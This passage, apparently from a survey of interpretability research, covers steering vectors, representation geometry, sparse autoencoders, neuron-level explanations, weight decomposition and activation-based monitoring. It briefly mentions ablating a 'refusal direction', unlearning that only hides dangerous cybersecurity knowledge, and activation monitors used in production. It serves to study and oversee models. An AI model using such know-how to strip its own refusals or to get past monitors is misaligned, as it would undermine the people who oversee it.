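Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives aren't obviously more natural. In a high-dimensional space, an average of many activations may not resemble any vector the model produces. Earlier studies also found that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than averages and damage the text less. Treating naturalness as decisive would require defining it and showing that the definition excludes the counterexamples, which Hewitt accepts may be possible.

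One possible standard for calling a steering vector natural is agreement between methods, meaning that the vector is made up of sparse features for the same concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this in the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT, with 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. By this standard, almost none of the usual steering vectors would be natural either. The mismatch could also come from flaws in the sparse features, in which case they can't serve as the standard.

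A useful definition would have to let researchers tell natural vectors from unnatural ones before seeing how they steer. It can't require a vector to have the same effect at every length, because that would make the hypothesis true by definition. It would also need to include most of the directions researchers already rely on, and to predict that these scale and add properly in new tests. Requiring the steered vector to stay close to vectors from real prompts is a reasonable start, but steering in a straight line between the average vectors for two weekdays fails that requirement in the middle.

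The experiments don't rule out that some directions are truly linear, and Hewitt doesn't claim otherwise. Hewitt also accepts that many concepts are easy to read with a linear probe, but considers models' linear use of a direction in some contexts "an interesting approximation" that is not strong enough for safety work to rely on. Because the experiments add vectors from outside, they show how a network responds to certain inputs to its layers, but not that the network itself ever uses one direction for four purposes.

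### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues want to keep the hypothesis but make it more specific. They counted 11 papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that many assume the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse features or steering. They argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the concept and the test data. "Truth is a direction" would become something like "at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe separates true from false statements about the location of cities". That claim could turn out to be false, and it wouldn't apply to counting or to later models.

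Such narrow claims are more useful if researchers can say when they hold. In one study in the survey, Merullo and colleagues looked at how often the two sides of a relation occur together in the training text. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, they found linear representations for common relations, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that researchers also have to say which representations count as the same. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so a property that differs between them isn't a property of the function.

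In attention, for example, the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores of 2 and 3 with the key (2, 3). If the weights change so that the queries become (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the key becomes (2, 1), the scores and the model's outputs stay the same, but the angle between the queries falls from 90° to 45°. Whether two concepts are perpendicular among the queries therefore depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights the model uses. This particular change doesn't affect the activation vectors between layers, where researchers make most of their claims about angles.

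Yao and colleagues also point out that a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has the direction (1, 1). The steering vector that adds A is (1, 0). Measuring A without also picking up B requires the probe (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with A and 0 with B. The probe and the steering vector for A are therefore 45° apart.

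Steering, probing, sparse sums and subspaces therefore each give a different version of the hypothesis, and evidence for one need not support another. Hewitt's results count against the steering version but not the probing version. The weekday circle contradicts the claim that each concept has one direction, but it fits the claim that each has a small flat subspace. Yao and colleagues find that a single study can mix versions. In a study of why models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues added a vector, whose length affects the result, and also removed its direction, which doesn't depend on length. They counted both as evidence for one "refusal direction".

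### Regions and curved parts

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes a different geometry to explain why the same steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. In the proposed geometry, each concept still has a central axis, but the plane perpendicular to it has a sensitive sector, where steering succeeds, and a non-sensitive sector, where it fails.

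In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), Shafran, Ronen and colleagues give up the idea that a direction has the same meaning everywhere. They divide the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions and describe each activation vector as

h ≈ μ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z₁₀w₁₀

where μ is the centre of a region and the ten vectors w are directions that apply only within it. The method assigns each vector to regions by probability, so a vector near a border can belong partly to several. It learned the regions from 100 million activation vectors, without labels. Some regions cover a broad theme such as films, with directions that separate genres. Others are narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose directions separate the contexts in which the word appears. A complex concept such as emotion usually takes up several neighbouring regions.

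To steer, Shafran and colleagues replace h with

(1 − α)h + αμ

for α between 0 and 1. This moves the vector towards a place, and it can't overshoot, whereas a steering vector pushes every activation equally far from wherever it started. Steering towards centres worked better than steering with sparse features in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high on a combination of coherence and fit to the concept. For finding which part of a vector controls an answer, the method beat a strong supervised baseline on 5 of 8 tasks.

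These results favour regions as a practical tool. They are weaker evidence about how the model works, because a description this flexible will fit many shapes. It uses 32,000 regions, each with a centre and 10 directions, for a total of 352,000 vectors. The regions also depend on how many the researchers choose. When there were more regions, a larger share of them were narrow, especially in Gemma.

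Mackey and colleagues keep the sum of directions and add curved parts:

h = a₁c₁ + … + aₖcₖ + p₁ + … + p_q

Each p is a point on a curve or surface, such as the circle of weekdays. The two kinds of part are separated using the tangent space, the set of directions in which a small move from h still follows the surface that real activation vectors form.

For a linear concept, the vector lies in its own tangent space. If the vector is (3, 0) and the strength of the concept can vary, nearby vectors such as (3.1, 0) also occur, so the tangent direction is (1, 0), the same as the vector's. On a circle around the origin, the vector (1, 0) has neighbours just above and below it, so the tangent direction is (0, 1), at right angles to the vector. Projecting h onto its tangent space therefore keeps the linear parts and removes the circular parts.

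They tested this on a network of width 16 that had two tasks. It added numbers modulo 53 using two circles, and it reproduced a list of eight numbers that it stored along straight directions. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the rest, it added perfectly but could no longer reproduce the list. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of what the J-lens could read was in the tangent part, except on some tasks with a known curved geometry.

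The small network is a favourable case because its circles are almost perfect and it has room to keep everything perpendicular. A curve that isn't centred on the origin would leave a trace in the tangent part. The J-lens reads along fixed directions, so it may be better at reading linear content, and its results can't show that linear content makes up most of what the model uses.

The tangent space offers one way to define naturalness. A small change to h would count as natural if it followed the surface of real activation vectors. Researchers could check this before they steer, without assuming that the surface is flat. But on a curved surface the natural directions differ from point to point, while a steering vector makes the same large change to h for every prompt.

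## Explaining answers by neurons and weights

Directions, regions and tangent spaces all describe the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Some researchers think an explanation should start instead from the parts of the layers that compute these vectors, either the neurons in the feed-forward blocks or the weights. This idea is older than today's language models. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, which Claude 3.5 Haiku stores on a curve.

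### One neuron and two Johns

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports this example. An automatically written description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't include the name.

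A Llama neuron has two vectors for reading, g and u, and one for writing, w. From the normalised running vector x it computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and adds a times w to the running vector. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −2, the activation a is about −7.9. If g · x is −4 instead, the gate is closed and a is only about 0.14. A neuron can therefore be strongly active with a negative sign, and it then adds a multiple of −w. The "John" neuron works this way, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

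The vector w is fixed after training. The context determines how much of w the neuron adds, and with which sign, but what it adds always lies on the same line. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" for this reason.

Many different vectors x can produce the same activation, so one neuron can activate on unrelated texts. For example, one neuron activates on texts about password cracking and on scripture, and in both cases it adds "John", a word that fits either context. Someone who looked only at the texts might conclude that the neuron is a meaningless mixture. Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, which ranks words by a vector's average effect on what the model may write.

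### Why researchers turned away from neurons

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs is called polysemantic. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, since neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though the concepts are perpendicular and don't outnumber the neurons.

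Real superposition needs more concepts than dimensions. Suppose three concepts share a plane, with directions 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first concept is present, with a strength of 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative ones to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If the first two concepts are present together, their dot products are only 0.5 each. If all three are present, their vectors cancel and every dot product is 0. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most things a text can be about.

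If neurons work like this, researchers have to recover the concepts before they can study anything else. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. From a vector h it computes the strengths fᵢ of many features, often tens of thousands, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

A common version adjusts all of these vectors and constants to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ small. The first term favors an accurate copy, the second favors using few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each direction dᵢ by reading the texts in which fᵢ is high.

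### What the autoencoder leaves out

The copy is never perfect. To judge how much the error matters, one can replace h with ĥ while the model runs and measure how well it still predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that doing this at a single layer usually makes a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a calculation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which can make the predictions even worse.

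Bushnaq's estimate is from 2024 and relies on extrapolating the relation between compute and loss, but the warning about how researchers report such errors still applies. They usually give the increase in prediction loss on an ordinary scale, but going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most training. An autoencoder can also rebuild most of a vector's variance and still miss something important. In Claude, a small share of a concept vector's variance had most of the effect on two-step answers, and minimising squared error gives little weight to such a small component.

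Barez and colleagues list further problems. Some features are dead, meaning they never activate, and some are duplicates. One concept may split into several narrower features, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one, so that the general feature fails to activate where it should. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set of features.

Curves cause a problem of their own. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, published in May 2026, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data containing doughnut shapes, spheres and Möbius strips. As they changed the number of directions used to rebuild each point, they saw three outcomes:

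| Outcome | How the features cover a shape | What it would look like for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering | a separate feature for each point | one feature per day |
| Dilution | features that each cover a stretch and partly overlap | one feature for Monday to Wednesday, another for Tuesday to Thursday |
| Compact capture | a few shared features that serve as coordinates | a few features whose strengths together give the day |

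Real networks showed dilution, meaning that different features covered different parts of a curve. On a curve of temperatures, for example, one feature was active at the cold end and another at the hot end. The ten overlapping features for Haiku's character count follow the same pattern. Each feature's label may be right about its own part without indicating that the parts form a curve, as happened with Goodfire's rhyme curve.

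Goodfire's researchers put some of the pieces back together by recording which features were active on which inputs, grouping the features whose activity was statistically related, and looking for a shape in the space each group spans. They found several curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B this way. They don't consider the method efficient, and are developing autoencoders to find such shapes directly.

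### A different reading of the early evidence

The case for autoencoders is weaker if neurons were never tangled. In October 2026, Cammarata, of Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misinterpreted its main examples of superposition. Cammarata had helped find one of them in 2019. In the image model InceptionV1, a car detector seemed to spread its output over neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car in an overlapping direction, from which later neurons could recover it. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and no one seems to have published a second circuit of the same kind.

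InceptionV1's last layer seemed even worse, since almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames this on flaws in the architecture and on weak tools. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

A more telling test compared versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, neurons in smaller versions should combine more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had several neurons for particular cars. This is good evidence about one family of image models, but it doesn't settle the question for language models, which have to represent a far wider range of things.

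Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to respond to new triggers related to its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its final set of triggers looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the intermediate steps.

Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. From these audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

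The models, tools and criteria all changed between these studies, so the increase is hard to interpret. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and it is a matter of judgement whether these responses are part of the same function. Cammarata accepts this and treats the percentages as rough.

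### Testing the descriptions

One way to limit that judgement is to test how well a description predicts when its neuron is active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a passage about Utah would be a harder comparison.

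In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, then tried to repair the damage using activations that a model had guessed from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was highly active, this undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The researchers found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, but that some are truly polysemantic.

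Shone and Dunlap instead started with what neurons add. They tested three common objections by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

One objection is that neurons mix concepts. A neuron's output vector w is fixed, but it could be the sum of "John" and something unrelated, and the neuron would then add both in every context. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is probably more reliable for concepts that have a word. The J-lens showed no numbers while Claude was counting characters to wrap text, so it could also miss a second contribution like a character count.

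The second objection is that each layer uses its own code, so comparing neurons from different layers makes little sense. Shone and Dunlap found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is plausible because all later layers read the same running sum and could hardly use a vector whose meaning kept changing.

Researchers can work out how a model recalls a fact even though the fact is spread over many neurons. It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For the capital of France, one might expect some neurons to add "Paris" and others to add something about France or about cities.

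This could also explain, without superposition, how a model stores more facts than it has neurons. Twenty neurons that each represent a broad property as present or absent have over a million possible combinations. Each fact could be stored as a combination, so no neuron would need to hold a whole fact or combine unrelated ones.

In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons, without further training, detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering with these neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. A neuron's output vector is a good candidate for a natural steering vector, at least at strengths the neuron normally reaches, because the model adds that vector in ordinary use. Hewitt's steering vectors, by contrast, came from gradient descent and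 might never occur in the model.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### How many neurons an explanation needs

Even when individual neurons are easy to describe, there can be too many to follow. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs at once. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

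That result covers one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the test around by fixing the permitted increase in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In the four families of models without a router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

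| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched the one block that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that block, it found that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

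The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons in a block responded to few distinct tokens partly because the router sent that block few kinds of token. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. It is unclear whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of block depends much less on the token.

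Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions to explain one word is impractical, even if every description is good. That count covers every neuron needed to preserve the whole prediction, but a narrower question can involve far fewer. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in layer 18 of Llama to 28 neurons, so someone who wants to know how a model adds can start with those and ignore the neurons that handle grammar. This approach still leaves out attention, which has no neurons of this kind.

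### Taking the weights apart

Neurons may also be the wrong way to divide up the feed-forward blocks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Bushnaq and colleagues take apart the weights instead. They express a weight matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write one direction, and they choose the parts so that as few as possible matter for any one input.

A small example shows why the inputs affect the choice. Take a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), where each row belongs to a neuron. We can split it in two ways:

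- By neuron. One part has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the other has (0, 0) and (1, −1).
- By input direction. One part has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and the other has (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Both pairs add up to the same matrix. The input (3, 3) produces (6, 0), which requires only the first neuron but both parts of the split by input direction. The input (3, 0) produces (3, 3), which requires both neurons but only one part of the split by input direction. If most real inputs look like (3, 0) or (0, 3), the split by input direction explains the matrix more simply, although each of its parts involves both neurons.

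The method can also test whether neurons are in superposition. If a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) used its neurons to do many more small calculations than it has neurons, we would expect its weights to break into more parts than neurons. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) reports that the decomposition found fewer live parts than neurons. Linsefors gives this as one reason to doubt that neurons use superposition, along with the argument that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This evidence is suggestive, but a method that favours few parts could miss calculations the model rarely needs.

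Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the running vector, where the pressure to compress is much greater. The smallest Llama 3 model has about 459,000 neurons, and their outputs are all added to a vector with 4,096 entries. Even if every neuron had a single clear role, their output vectors couldn't all be perpendicular.

This makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret. One neuron's direct influence on a later one depends on the dot product of the first neuron's output vector with the second's reading vectors. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.016, so almost every pair of neurons has some connection. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model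 does. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Turner and colleagues are studying the problem in a one-layer transformer, where they can measure how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps.

### Data structures and operators

Neurons have one mathematical advantage over directions in the running vector. If we rotate all the running vectors and adjust the matrices that read and write them, the model's outputs stay the same, provided we first fold the normalisation's learned factors into those matrices. So the individual entries of a running vector have no special meaning, and researchers have to search for directions that do. Neurons can't be rotated like this without changing the outputs, because the non-linear function acts on each one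 separately. For example, setting negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Rotating the running vectors changes their individual entries but preserves every distance and angle between them. This is an argument against interpreting single entries, but not against interpreting the loops and curves the vectors form.

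Researchers who study geometry reply that an algorithm can't be understood apart from the data it works on. Goodfire compares a network's representations to data structures, and its computations to the operators that turn old structures into new ones. By the same analogy, someone who didn't know about bits could only partly work out how a laptop sorts a list. Goodfire publishes research on both sides of this question, and some people have worked on both. It also says that a catalogue of curves and surfaces is "only half the battle", because it doesn't show what the network does with them.

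Llama's calendar arithmetic supports this reply. Researchers needed the number circles to explain how the 28 neurons add. They also needed evidence about the computation to see that the model wasn't using the loop of weekdays to add.

Anthropic's interpretability team has become less optimistic about fully explaining a model's mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's move away from its long-term aim of breaking models down into understandable components and explaining how they interact. A full account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now puts more weight on research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

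Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that turn activations into text, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. People can use these tools without knowing which neurons or weights produced a vector.
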